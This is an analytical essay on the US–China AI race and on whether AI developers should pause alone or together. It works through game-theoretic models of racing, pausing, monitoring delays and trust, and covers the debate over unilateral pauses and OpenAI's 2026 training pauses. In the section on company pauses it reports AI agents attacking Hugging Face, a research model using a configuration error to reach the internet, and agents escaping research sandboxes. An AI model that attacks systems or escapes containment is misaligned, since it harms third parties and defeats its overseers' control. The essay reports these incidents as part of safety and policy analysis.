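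Amodei's view that the lead over China limits any American slowdown is right if the follower's pace doesn't depend on the leader's. A leader seven months ahead could then delay by at most seven months before the follower caught up. If the follower advances partly by building on the leader's work, the leader could delay longer, because part of any delay would slow the follower too.

How much too strict this is depends on the follower. Amodei hoped to gain a year or two for alignment research. A leader that halves its speed for two years gains one year, because it reaches each level of capability a year later than it otherwise would. If it started seven months ahead, it would finish five months behind an unaffected follower, level with a self-reliant one, and about 2.5 months ahead of a dependent one. Gaining a second year would take two more years at half speed and leave the leader three or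 four months behind the self-reliant follower but still two months ahead of the dependent one.

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, doubts that a number like this would settle anything. People in Washington told Qian that the United States should get further ahead to be more comfortable with pacing. When Qian asked how far was enough, nobody had a clear answer, and their policies implied that a larger lead was always better. Amodei also wrote that the lead should be "as large as possible".

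Qian attributes this to anxiety more than to evidence. Chinese models trail in tests month after month, so people who fear losing point to other Chinese strengths, such as talent, electricity, data or the popularity of open-weight models. Qian argues that most of these would make little difference during a slowdown. For instance, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips China lacks. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

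The reaction to Kimi K3 fits Qian's description. The day after the model's release, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that America's commanding lead was gone, partly because Kimi had beaten the best American models in one type of coding test. A joint government assessment that put Kimi K3 six months behind in cyber capabilities got less attention. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, has used even the American lead as an argument for speed, saying that "every month counts" because the United States was only six to nine months ahead. By that reasoning, a lead of a few months could never justify slowing down.

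Qian is persuasive about the politics, but it doesn't follow that the present lead is large enough. A self-reliant follower would threaten a leader that slowed down a lot, whether people in Washington were anxious or calm. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) accepts that the United States has room to slow down, but argues that it would also need to make a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint.

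Some ways of widening the lead would also speed up the development that pacing is supposed to slow. Export controls hold the follower back, but Qian notes that people also propose pushing American AI forward, including through AI that improves itself. It would make more sense to decide how much extra time safety research needs and calculate the necessary lead from that. A leader that halves its speed for two years to gain one extra year would need to start 12 months ahead of an unaffected follower and 7 months ahead of a self-reliant one. It would need no lead over a dependent follower, which moves at only 0.3 on its own.

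## When is it rational for one side to pause alone?

A leader that pauses gives up some of its chance of winning, but if it keeps going it may lose control of what it builds. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, by Edward Roussel and colleagues (May 2026), compares these two dangers. Subversion, the case in which the leader pauses while the follower sprints, comes from the paper's model.

### A choice between racing and pausing

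Two countries are trying to build superintelligence, and each chooses once whether to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but both sides now lose C if there is a catastrophe. Only the winner's system can cause one. That system is always safe if the winner paused, and safe with probability s if the winner raced. Roussel and colleagues set s at 0.85 after looking at surveys of AI researchers.

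The better side doesn't always win. When both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is the capability gap and σ is the uncertainty about the technology. A leader that is ahead by exactly σ wins 73 percent of the time. Racing against a rival that pauses is like moving forward by 1 − s, or 0.15, on the capability scale. It multiplies a side's odds of winning by k = e^((1 − s)/σ), which is about 4.5 when σ is 0.1.

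Suppose that W is 1, σ is 0.1, the leader is ahead by 0.2 and the follower races. If the leader races too, it wins 88 percent of the time, and the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent whoever wins. Its expected payoff is 0.88 × 0.85 − 0.15C, or about 0.75 − 0.15C. If the leader pauses, it wins only 62 percent of the time, but a catastrophe can happen only if the follower wins, so the risk falls to 0.38 × 0.15, or 5.7 percent. Its expected payoff is then about 0.62 − 0.057C. Pausing is better if C is above 1.35, so it can be rational even when the harm from a catastrophe is only somewhat greater than the value of a safe win.

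The same comparison gives each side a threshold for each action its rival might take. A side should pause if C is above the threshold in the table.

| Who is choosing | Threshold for C | Level rivals (Δ = 0) | Δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, if the follower pauses | W(1 − 1/k)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1 | 1.6 | below 0 |
| Leader, if the follower races | sW(k − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1 | 8.9 | 1.35 |
| Follower, if the leader pauses | W(1 − 1/k)P/(1 − s) − 1 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
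| Follower, if the leader races | sW(k − 1)P/(1 − s) − 1 | 8.9 | 16.4 |

Equally capable rivals both race if C is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values, each wants to pause only if the other does, as in a stag hunt. Roussel and colleagues call this case Trust.

With a gap of 0.2, there is no stag hunt. Both sides race if C is below 1.35. If C is between 1.35 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races. These are the payoffs when C is 2, with the leader's first.

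| | Follower pauses | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| **Leader races** | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

Whatever the other side does, the leader does better by pausing and the follower does better by racing. The leader pauses even though it knows the follower will take advantage, because its payoff when the follower races is 0.51 if it pauses and 0.45 if it races.

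If C is between 3.6 and 16.4, the follower does whatever the leader does. The leader still prefers to pause whether or not the follower does, so both pause. A leader that kept racing because it saw its rival racing would be mistaken, since the rival is racing only because the leader is.

Trust stops mattering when the gap Δ is above (1 − s) + σ ln s, which is about 0.13 in this example. Above that threshold, there is no range in which both sides would pause but neither would go first. The threshold is slightly less than the 0.15 that a racing follower gains on a leader that pauses, so a leader can stop worrying about trust roughly once its lead is as long as the delay.

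However, a longer lead makes the follower less willing to join a pause. At a gap of 0.4, the follower joins only if C is above 4.1, because it has almost nothing to lose by gambling. When it does gamble, it overtakes the paused leader only 8 percent of the time, so the risk of catastrophe is about 1 percent. Export controls that widened the gap would therefore make a joint pause harder to reach and a lone pause safer.

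### How long a pause the leader can afford

Roussel and colleagues don't say how many months their gap of 0.2 represents. If it is the roughly seven months between American and Chinese models, the delay from pausing (0.15) is a little over five months, and σ is three and a half months. Extending the model to pauses of other lengths, with everything else held fixed, assumes that a pause of any length removes the whole 15 percent risk and that the follower's speed doesn't depend on the leader's.

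| Length of pause | C needed against a level rival | C needed against a rival seven months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | any | any |
| 3 months | 2.8 | any |
| 6 months | 11.9 | 2.1 |
| 12 months | 83.5 | 19.2 |

The required C rises so steeply because each extra month of pausing multiplies the rival's odds of winning. A leader seven months ahead can rationally pause for three months however small C is, and for six months if it thinks a catastrophe would be a little over twice as bad as winning is good. The extra year that Amodei hoped for would require a C of about 19, or less if the follower slowed down because it had nothing to copy.

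A company and a country can fall in different columns. Anthropic and OpenAI are nearly level, so either would be in the middle column if it paused alone. A US law that stopped every American company would put the country in the last column, where a six-month pause is much easier to justify, even without any promise from China.

### A follower that cares less about losing

W is 1 for both sides in all these figures. A follower that can sell cheap versions of the leader's inventions loses less by coming second, so its W may be lower.

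Roussel and colleagues give both sides the same W. The following extension lowers W to 0.2 for the follower alone, keeping the gap at 0.2 and σ at 0.1. The follower answers a pause with a pause when C is above 4.56W − 1. That threshold was about 3.6 with the original W, and it falls to −0.09 when W is 0.2. Because C can't be negative, this follower pauses whenever the leader does.

There is then no case in which only the leader pauses. If C is above 1.35, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower joins it. If C is lower, the two are in a stag hunt, and the leader can bring about a joint pause by visibly pausing first. It doesn't need a promise from the follower beforehand, because the follower's best response is to pause too.

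This result is less secure than it sounds. When C is close to zero, the follower's payoff is 0.824 if it pauses and 0.819 if it races, a difference far too small to rely on. At C = 2, the difference is 0.12. The threshold is negative only if W is below about 0.22. When W is 0.5, the follower joins only if C is above 1.3.

W measures how much a side minds its rival getting the prize, which is different from how much it wants the prize itself. The follower in the earlier example, which feared subjugation, would have a W near 1 even though it had little interest in the prize. DeepSeek could have a low W even though its founder badly wants AGI, if he thought the company would thrive by copying whatever Californian companies released. Sales of cheap models are therefore poor evidence of a low W.

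### What the model counts as a pause

In this model, somebody builds superintelligence even when both sides pause. The two sides' chances of winning still add up to 100 percent, so the leader gets 0.88 from a mutual pause, nearly as much as from a certain win. Roussel and colleagues call the choice a moratorium, but the formula describes something more like careful building. For the same reason, σ really represents luck in who gets there first, although they intend it to represent doubt about whether superintelligence is possible.

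Suppose instead that a mutual pause stops the race, and that both sides value this outcome at 0, the same as losing safely. A side that continued alone would get 0.85 − 0.15C, so it would stop only if C were above 5.7, the same threshold as in the simple stag hunt with a 15 percent risk. The threshold is the same for leader and follower because either would eventually get there if the other stopped. In the original model, the follower's threshold was 3.6 and the leader would join a pause at any C, so that model makes a mutual pause look too easy, especially for the leader. If both sides prefer the present world to losing safely and value it at 0.5, the threshold falls to 2.3.

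The meaning of "pause" may also explain a disagreement about which side would want a joint pause more. In the model, the leader gains more than the follower when a mutual race becomes a mutual pause, because it was already the likely winner and the pause makes its win safe. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary dialogue, the supporter of a pause argues instead that China has the stronger incentive to stop because it is losing the race. The model is right if pausing means building more carefully, but if it means stopping, the supporter is right, because the leader gives up a prize it would probably have won.

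A leader that stops completely will lose to a follower that keeps going, and the follower's system carries the same 15 percent risk. The leader then gets −0.15C by stopping and 0.75 − 0.15C by racing. C cancels out, as it did in Tan's model, so no catastrophe is bad enough to make stopping worthwhile. Pausing alone can therefore be rational only if the leader can still win, or if its pause makes the follower more careful or makes it stop too. For instance, if a follower with no rival took enough care to bring the risk down to 10 percent, the leader should stop whenever C is above 15.

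The model also assumes that pausing removes all danger, which nobody expects of a real pause. If the leader's system still had a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe after the pause, C would have to be 2.5 rather than 1.35 for the leader to pause against a racing follower. At 10 percent, C would have to be 6.1.

The model also assumes that more dangerous racing is faster. Doubling the risk from racing to 30 percent makes the leader less willing to pause alone, raising its threshold from 1.35 to 4.3, because the follower also becomes faster. If racing were more dangerous but no faster, the leader would be more willing to pause.

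Roussel and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits, including that the game is played once and that the loser might still build a system of its own. They also suggest adding a third option between racing and pausing, in which a country continues but puts more effort into safety. That would bring the model closer to pacing, the subject of most American proposals.

### The argument over stopping anyway

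In the autumn of 2026, a group of people who all take AI catastrophe seriously argued about whether a careful company should stop alone. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, started the argument with a post called "Against SURA", short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the definition, under which safety-minded companies must stop, their employees must quit, and countries must restrict AI, whatever anyone else does and "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

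In a later reply, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander wrote that his first choice was a mutual pause that included governments, and his second was a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He doubts the first will happen, so he wants to protect a fallback he calls Plan C. As *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik Buterin, 2026) describes it, the careful companies first race to widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause together and use the lead to make one system safe, which they release at the last moment before the careless companies catch up. A careful company that has already stopped can't carry out this plan, because it is no longer building a lead to use.

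An example with invented numbers shows how strong the argument against pausing alone can be. Suppose a careful company has a 60 percent chance of winning the race and a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. If one of its less careful rivals wins instead, the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent. If everyone keeps racing, the overall risk is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 30, or 21 percent. If the careful company stops for good and nobody follows, the risk rises to 30 percent. Assume the risk is zero if everybody follows. Stopping then reduces the expected risk only if the chance that the others follow is above 30 percent, which seems a lot to expect of companies assumed to be less careful.

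Geoffrey Irving (2026) replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of the idea. In Irving's version, a frontier company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments. It moves the people who did that work to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, it resumes training. The company defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is easier than agreeing on a definition with others, and later adjusts it to fit what other companies and countries do.

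The right to resume makes a large difference in the example. Suppose the company waits, sees that nobody has followed, and starts again with its chance of winning reduced from 60 to 50 percent. The risk is then 22.5 percent instead of 30, and the pause is worth trying if the others are more than about 7 percent likely to follow. Keeping the staff also matters, because the company has to be able to speed up again, like the leader in Osborne's race.

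Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks AI development, once stopped, is unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time. This is her answer to people who fear stopping too much. It also supports Irving, whose pause depends on companies being able to restart.

The harder problem is deciding whether others have followed. Irving doubts that persuading a company to agree to a conditional pause is strictly easier than persuading it simply to pause, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about other people's intentions, which companies seldom do. The objection also applies to his own proposal. If the leader stopped for three months, a Chinese follower that stopped too would still be seven months behind, and one that kept going would be about four months behind. Test results alone wouldn't show whether the follower had paused, since the measured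 gap has varied by more than three months without any pause.

In his reply to Alexander, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Plan A probably won't happen and that many of the ways to survive involve something like Plan C, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He also agrees that SURA, if everyone carried it out in full, would damage Plan C. But he doesn't think this means one more resignation or call to stop does harm, since these can also help bring about a joint pause. He rejects outright the argument that building something dangerous is acceptable because someone else would build it anyway.

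He is also less confident that the careful companies would succeed. Alexander had written that a really good version of Plan C would work at least 90 percent of the time, though he puts the overall chance of doom at 25 percent. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment alone with a lead of six to 12 months. Zvi thinks the companies, judging by how they work now, would very likely fail even if the method were sound. If they are right, the careful company's 15 percent risk in the example should be closer to 30. At 30, the risk is the same whoever wins, so the careful company would not increase it by stopping.

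Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to the plan for a different reason. He says it is in practice the same as cruder calls for American dominance, since both have the good side build dangerous AI before the bad side can. Most developers probably think they are more responsible than their rivals, and any developer that thinks so can reason this way. If they all act on that reasoning, nobody pauses until one of them is far enough ahead, which the others are working to prevent.

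### What each side has to assume about the follower

Alexander's argument holds only if a company's rivals will keep racing after it stops, are close enough to win, and are more dangerous than it is. The argument is strongest for a single American company whose nearest rivals are also American. In that case, it hardly matters whether Chinese companies want to reach the frontier or just sell cheap models.

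The argument is weaker for countries, although his definition of SURA covers both. An American ban would stop the careless American companies along with the careful ones, leaving only China, which is seven months behind. The ban would then be a mistake only if China continued at roughly its present speed, wanted to reach the frontier, and would be more careless once there. ChinaTalk concluded that the United States would not necessarily need an agreement with China to slow down, though it was discussing a slowdown and not a complete stop.

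Irving's pause works only if rivals' decisions depend on what the leader does. In the model, this is true of a follower whose C is between 3.6 and 16.4, or whose W is low. The pause would fail against a rival that races whatever happens, but the right to resume limits the damage. It would also have little effect on a follower that was never trying to reach the frontier. Such a follower might keep releasing cheap models throughout the pause, and a nervous company could easily take this as a reason to resume.

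*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) proposes much the same thing for a whole country. Eli Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American development should resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it can without losing. They think that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, so they see the pause mainly as a way to get an agreement. That requires the Chinese government to take the pause as a sign of good faith. It would respond very differently if it saw the pause as a sign of weakness, or as a trick by a country hiding better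 models.

Plan C also depends on the follower staying behind, because the careful companies plan to use their lead later and must still have it then. Waiting makes sense if the lead is growing, because a given delay will then use up a smaller share of it and safety researchers will have better models to study. Waiting makes less sense if the lead stays at about seven months while each month brings more progress. The companies may also fail to recognize the critical point until they have passed it.

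### Pauses that companies have tried

Anthropic once made a promise close to the first part of SURA. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to stop training more capable models if its safeguards weren't ready for them, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that promise when it revised the policy in February 2026. Like Alexander, it argued that if careful developers stopped and others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. The revised policy still provides for a delay while Anthropic believes that it has a significant lead, so OpenAI can remove Anthropic's obligation to delay by keeping up. This condition is close to the leader's threshold in Roussel and colleagues' model, which falls as the lead grows.

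In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Zvi thinks it sometimes does and sometimes doesn't. Amodei also wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. That promise applies regardless of what rivals do, so it is stricter than the February policy, but Anthropic itself would decide when the condition had been met.

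OpenAI has paused some of its work twice. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it shut down research-cluster workloads in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, then restarted them one at a time as it secured them. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, OpenAI said it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its coming model Astra might be able to carry out critically dangerous cyberattacks. It said that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

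OpenAI would restart training when it had fixed its own systems, and it didn't make restarting depend on its rivals. In its statement, it didn't say what they were doing or ask them to pause too. The pause was also narrower than the one Irving describes. Smaller training runs, other research and work on products for customers continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

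A rival at the same capability level gains little from a two-week pause, and in the extended model a pause that short is worthwhile at any C if it removes the danger. This pause did not remove the danger. In September, another of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on October 1.

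OpenAI expects that it may need to "hit pause" again, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses AI training, launches ‘extensive’ review after multiple rogue agent incidents*. Each pause may set the company back only a little, but the delays add up. Ten two-week pauses in a year would total more than four and a half months. If all ten were needed to remove the 15 percent risk, a company level with its rivals should accept them only if C were above about 6.7.

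## Can restraint last when each side watches the other?

Companies can change their minds about whether to race or pause. OpenAI stopped and restarted training twice in 2026, and any rival that noticed could have responded. The thresholds for pausing unilaterally don't account for this, because they come from a game in which each side moves only once. Drew Fudenberg, one of the economists who modelled patent races in the 1980s, and Andrew Koh have since built two models in which rivals keep watching each other. The players are companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to the United States and China.

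### A race against safety research

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a steady speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the level that safety research can handle. Above that level, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can strike at any time, and the risk can grow as that firm moves further ahead of safety research. During a pause, the danger from existing models remains until safety research catches up.

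Pacing here means developing at speed g once a firm has reached the safety threshold, so that it stays exactly on the threshold.

A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profit at the rate e^(αA − βB). Profit rises with the firm's own progress at rate α and falls with its rival's progress at the smaller rate β. Development itself costs nothing.

Suppose the firms are level and on the threshold. If both race instead of pacing, each moves faster by 1 − g, so their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). In return they accept some risk of disaster, which Fudenberg and Koh summarize as an effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth exactly as much as it is worth under the actual, changing risk. Two cutoffs then divide the possible outcomes:

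- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not, because either firm would do better by racing.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing in all circumstances is not.

The upper cutoff doesn't contain β because it applies to a firm whose rival will race anyway. The rival's progress hurts that firm whatever it does, so by slowing down it gives up the full (1 − g)α of growth. In the main example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between them, the firms are in a stag hunt that goes on indefinitely.

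The meaning of these numbers depends on the unit of time. If it is ten years, profits grow by about 10 percent a year when both firms race, and the cutoffs are hazards of 5 and 10 percent a year. If it is one year, profits nearly triple every year, and the chance of disaster within a year must reach 39 percent before pacing can last and 63 percent before it is worthwhile against a rival that always races. Restraint is therefore much harder to sustain in a booming industry. But firms in the model lose only their profits in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

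Faster safety research helps restraint last. At a g of 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Racing also becomes less dangerous, because the frontier moves ahead of safety research more slowly, but the benefit of racing shrinks by at least as much. Patience also helps if the danger grows during the race, because a patient firm gives more weight to the later, riskier years.

### A leader that lets itself be caught

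In the equilibrium that leads to pacing, a firm that is behind always races. A leader on the threshold paces until the follower catches up, and then both pace.

In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the leader is ahead by 0.1. If the leader slows down, the follower gains on it at speed 0.5 and catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the follower then keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for only a brief period of safety. Slowing down is then worth 0.3396 times the leader's initial rate of profit, while racing from the start is worth 0.3448 times that rate, so the leader races. If the follower paces after catching up, slowing down is worth about 0.370 times that rate, which is more than racing.

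Their formulas also give the leader's payoffs at other levels of danger.

| Effective hazard | Race from the start | Pace until caught, then both race | Pace until caught, then both pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.389 | 0.370 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.340 | 0.370 |
| 1.5 | 0.286 | 0.307 | 0.370 |

In the last row, a firm does better by slowing down even if its rival never does, because it gains more from the safe interval than it loses by giving up some of its lead. This is true only for a firm that is ahead. If the firms are level and only one slows down, the other sets the frontier and the danger is the same as before.

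The middle row shows that a failed attempt at restraint can do little harm when the leader is able to resume racing. The leader loses 0.005 if the follower races on and gains 0.025 if the follower paces. It should therefore try if it thinks the follower is at least 17 percent likely to pace, which supports Irving's case for a pause that a company can reverse.

A larger lead, however, makes the attempt less attractive. With a gap of 0.2, the leader would need to be 48 percent sure that the follower would pace. If the hazard is a constant 0.9, a leader more than about 0.29 ahead races on even if it is certain that the follower would pace. A gap of 0.29 is about three and a half months of full-speed progress if the unit of time is a year, and almost three years if it is a decade. A seven-month lead could therefore be small or too large to give up, depending on the unit.

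In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, a long lead made it easier to pause alone, because only the final win mattered. In the model discussed here, the leader earns more every day it is ahead, and it has to wait longer for shared restraint if the follower has further to catch up. Which result applies to AI depends on whether the main reward for being ahead is a final victory or a stream of profits. Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI wins" assumes a final victory, but the situation of a company selling subscriptions is closer to a stream of profits.

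Starting late also makes restraint harder. Suppose the firms are equally capable but already above the safety threshold, with the hazard still at 0.9. They will pause only if safety research can catch up within about 0.12 units of time, which is six weeks if the unit is a year and 15 months if it is a decade. If catching up would take longer, profit-maximizing firms keep racing, because by pausing they would give up growth and still face much of the danger. Alexander's Plan C, a late pause by careful companies, would need people who care about more than profit, or a safety problem they could solve quickly.

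Some evidence suggests that people who are behind race harder. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that a player's position in the race and the opponent's behavior both mattered for how unsafely people developed AI. These patterns came from exploratory analysis, not from tests planned in advance. Players also risked only their own payoffs, so the experiment can't show whether they would hold back to avoid a disaster that hurt their rival too.

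### What rivals can't see

So far we have assumed that each firm sees the other's progress immediately. In practice, companies keep models to themselves for months, as Anthropic's unreleased models show. Redwood Research, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, gives the older example of GPT-4, which OpenAI finished pretraining about seven months before releasing it.

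Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay L between developing a model and deploying it. Until a model is deployed, the rival can't see it, and it produces neither profit nor danger. Each firm paces as long as everything it sees is consistent with the other pacing, and races forever once it sees a violation. A firm that cheats can therefore race unseen for a time L and build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds. The rival can't close that lead, because both firms are then moving at full speed.

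Below the lower cutoff, pacing cannot last, however short the delay. Above the upper cutoff, it can last however long the delay is. Between the cutoffs, it can last only if the delay is short enough. With the main example's numbers and a constant hazard, the longest tolerable delay is about 0.09 if the hazard is 0.6, and 0.61 if the hazard is 0.9. If time is measured in years, these delays are about one month and a little over seven months. A delay as long as GPT-4's would be just tolerable at the higher hazard and far too long at the lower one.

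The longer release delays that ChinaTalk considered may preserve the American lead, but they also give American companies more time to race without Chinese companies noticing. Chinese companies are easier to check through their releases because their delays are shorter. If the United States wanted restraint to be mutual, it would have to show more of what its companies do internally.

Outside evaluators could shorten the delay without companies releasing models earlier. Fudenberg and Koh give METR as an example of an organization that could follow a company's internal progress. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a pilot project which showed that evaluators can assess a whole company's risks periodically, rather than one model at its release. METR also examined internal work in its study of research at Anthropic. An annual assessment wouldn't help much if the longest tolerable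 delay is one month, and the rival also has to believe the result.

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, publishing capabilities could alarm close rivals. In the delay model, the same information supports restraint because firms can respond to what they see. But the delay model assumes that an AI system is harmless until it is deployed, and OpenAI's research models have attacked other computers and escaped onto the internet. A hidden race to build such systems is therefore dangerous even before anyone outside the firms discovers it.

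### When stopping is permanent

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask how far two such firms would go before stopping.

In this earlier model, each firm develops at full speed until it stops. It cannot restart, perhaps because it has lost the teams and infrastructure it would need. A firm that has stopped still earns money from its existing AI models, but its rival can take customers from it by continuing to develop. Only development is dangerous, so the risk ends once both firms have stopped.

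If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends between two limits in every equilibrium. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had never made any progress. The upper limit is where a firm would stop if it believed, at every moment, that its rival was about to stop. At that point, even a firm as optimistic as possible about getting ahead no longer finds the extra profit worth the risk. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too, so neither goes further.

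Perfect monitoring guarantees that the race ends, but these limits can still be dangerous because the race may end very late. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firms divide a market according to their relative capability, and the hazard rises as they advance. If capability didn't affect the division of the market, both firms would stop at a capability of 1.0, by which time the chance of disaster would have reached 22 percent. With moderate rivalry, the lower limit is 1.9, with a 44 percent chance of disaster by that point, and the upper limit is 3.5, with a 78 percent chance.

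### Waiting to stop second

Now suppose a firm learns only after some delay that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh make the delay random and give an example in which stopping immediately would be best for both firms. When the delay averages 2 units of time, a firm can expect these payoffs, measured against its current rate of profit:

| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10 |
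| The rival stops now, and this firm stops when it finds out | 5.45 |
| This firm stops now, and the rival stops when it finds out | 3.24 |
| Both race forever | 1.18 |
| This firm stops now, and the rival never stops | 0.74 |

A firm does much better by stopping first than by racing forever, but better still by stopping second, so each is tempted to hold out until it learns that the other has stopped. Economists call this a war of attrition. The frontier then goes past the upper limit that applied when monitoring was perfect. If firms learn of each other's actions quickly enough, every equilibrium still ends in a stop, and the average overshoot is of the same order as the delay in learning.

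Both firms can race forever if news about the other arrives slowly enough. In the example, this requires an average delay of 15 units of time, although a disaster would strike after 1 unit on average if they kept racing. Even poor monitoring rules out an endless race when both firms know that the other is rational and that the danger is this severe.

### Doubts about whether the rival will ever stop

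A firm may also suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever it sees. The rival might be reckless or not believe in the danger. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy" and let each firm assign a probability p to its rival being rational.

Suppose both firms plan to stop on an agreed date. If the rival is rational, a firm that stops on time gets 10 instead of the 5.45 it would get by waiting for confirmation, a gain of 4.55. If the rival is crazy, the firm gets 0.74 by stopping on time instead of 1.18 by waiting, a loss of 0.44. If p is the probability that the rival is rational, the firm should stop on time when 4.55p is at least 0.44(1 − p), so p must be at least about 9 percent.

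Going first without such a plan takes more trust. The gain if the rival is rational is then 3.24 − 1.18, or 2.06, and p has to be about 17 percent. The two thresholds create three zones:

- Below 9 percent, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
- Between 9 and 17 percent, the firms may stop together or race forever, depending on what each expects.
- Above 17 percent, an endless race between two rational firms becomes increasingly unlikely. When each thinks the other is as likely to be rational as not, the chance is at most about 4 percent.

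These thresholds are low because racing is almost suicidal in the example. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, there is no middle zone, and every equilibrium is an endless race unless p is above about 38 percent. Restraint therefore requires more trust when the danger is moderate than when it is extreme.

Faster monitoring can make things worse for firms with little trust. Suppose p is about 8 percent. If the average monitoring delay is longer than 2.3 units, an agreed stop can work, because waiting for confirmation would mean racing for a long time. If the delay is between 0.56 and 2.3 units, the wait is short enough that each firm would hold out for confirmation instead of stopping on time. But stopping first is still too risky, so both race forever. Below 0.56, a rival learns of a stop so quickly that a firm can risk stopping first. In this example, the problem arises only when p is roughly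 between 7 and 12 percent, so it is a weak argument against better monitoring in general, but a better one against expecting a small improvement in monitoring to make up for a lack of trust.

Americans usually apply this kind of doubt to China, but a Chinese official who heard Trump reject a slowdown would have at least as much reason to wonder whether the United States would ever stop. Inspectors can report that a company is still training or confirm that it has stopped, but they can't show in advance that a government would stop if its rival did. A visible pause by the leader gives some evidence of that, though in this model the pause would be permanent, so the leader would give up a lot by making it. In the later model the leader gives up less because firms can resume, but that model doesn't include doubts about the rival's rationality.

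### A follower that stays behind

Both models give the rivals the same payoffs, so neither is a good fit for a follower that prefers to sell cheap AI systems. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, development is free and a firm that is behind adds no danger, so it always gains by racing. A real follower has to use chips for development that could otherwise serve customers. It may also hold back in return for something else, as in *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), where a laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries.

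If a follower chooses to stay behind, the leader can slow down without the follower catching up. Fudenberg and Koh don't prove that this removes the main obstacle to restraint, and a simple extension of their model suggests that it may not.

Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9, the other numbers are as in the main example, and the follower develops at speed 0.5 whatever the leader does. Pacing is worth 0.400 to the leader, more than the 0.370 it got when the follower caught up. But racing is worth 0.417, because the follower no longer races in response, so the leader races. Against any follower whose speed doesn't depend on the leader's, the leader paces only if the hazard is above the upper cutoff, which is 1 here. When the hazard was between 0.5 and 1, the prospect of a mutual race made restraint worthwhile.

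A follower that drafts has the opposite effect. Suppose it copies so well that it always matches the leader's speed and stays the same distance behind. Racing then gains the leader no ground and is worth only 0.345, while pacing is still worth 0.400. The leader will pace whenever the hazard is above the lower cutoff, without needing a promise from the follower or having to trust it. In that case, distillation would give American companies a reason to slow down, although they are trying to prevent it.

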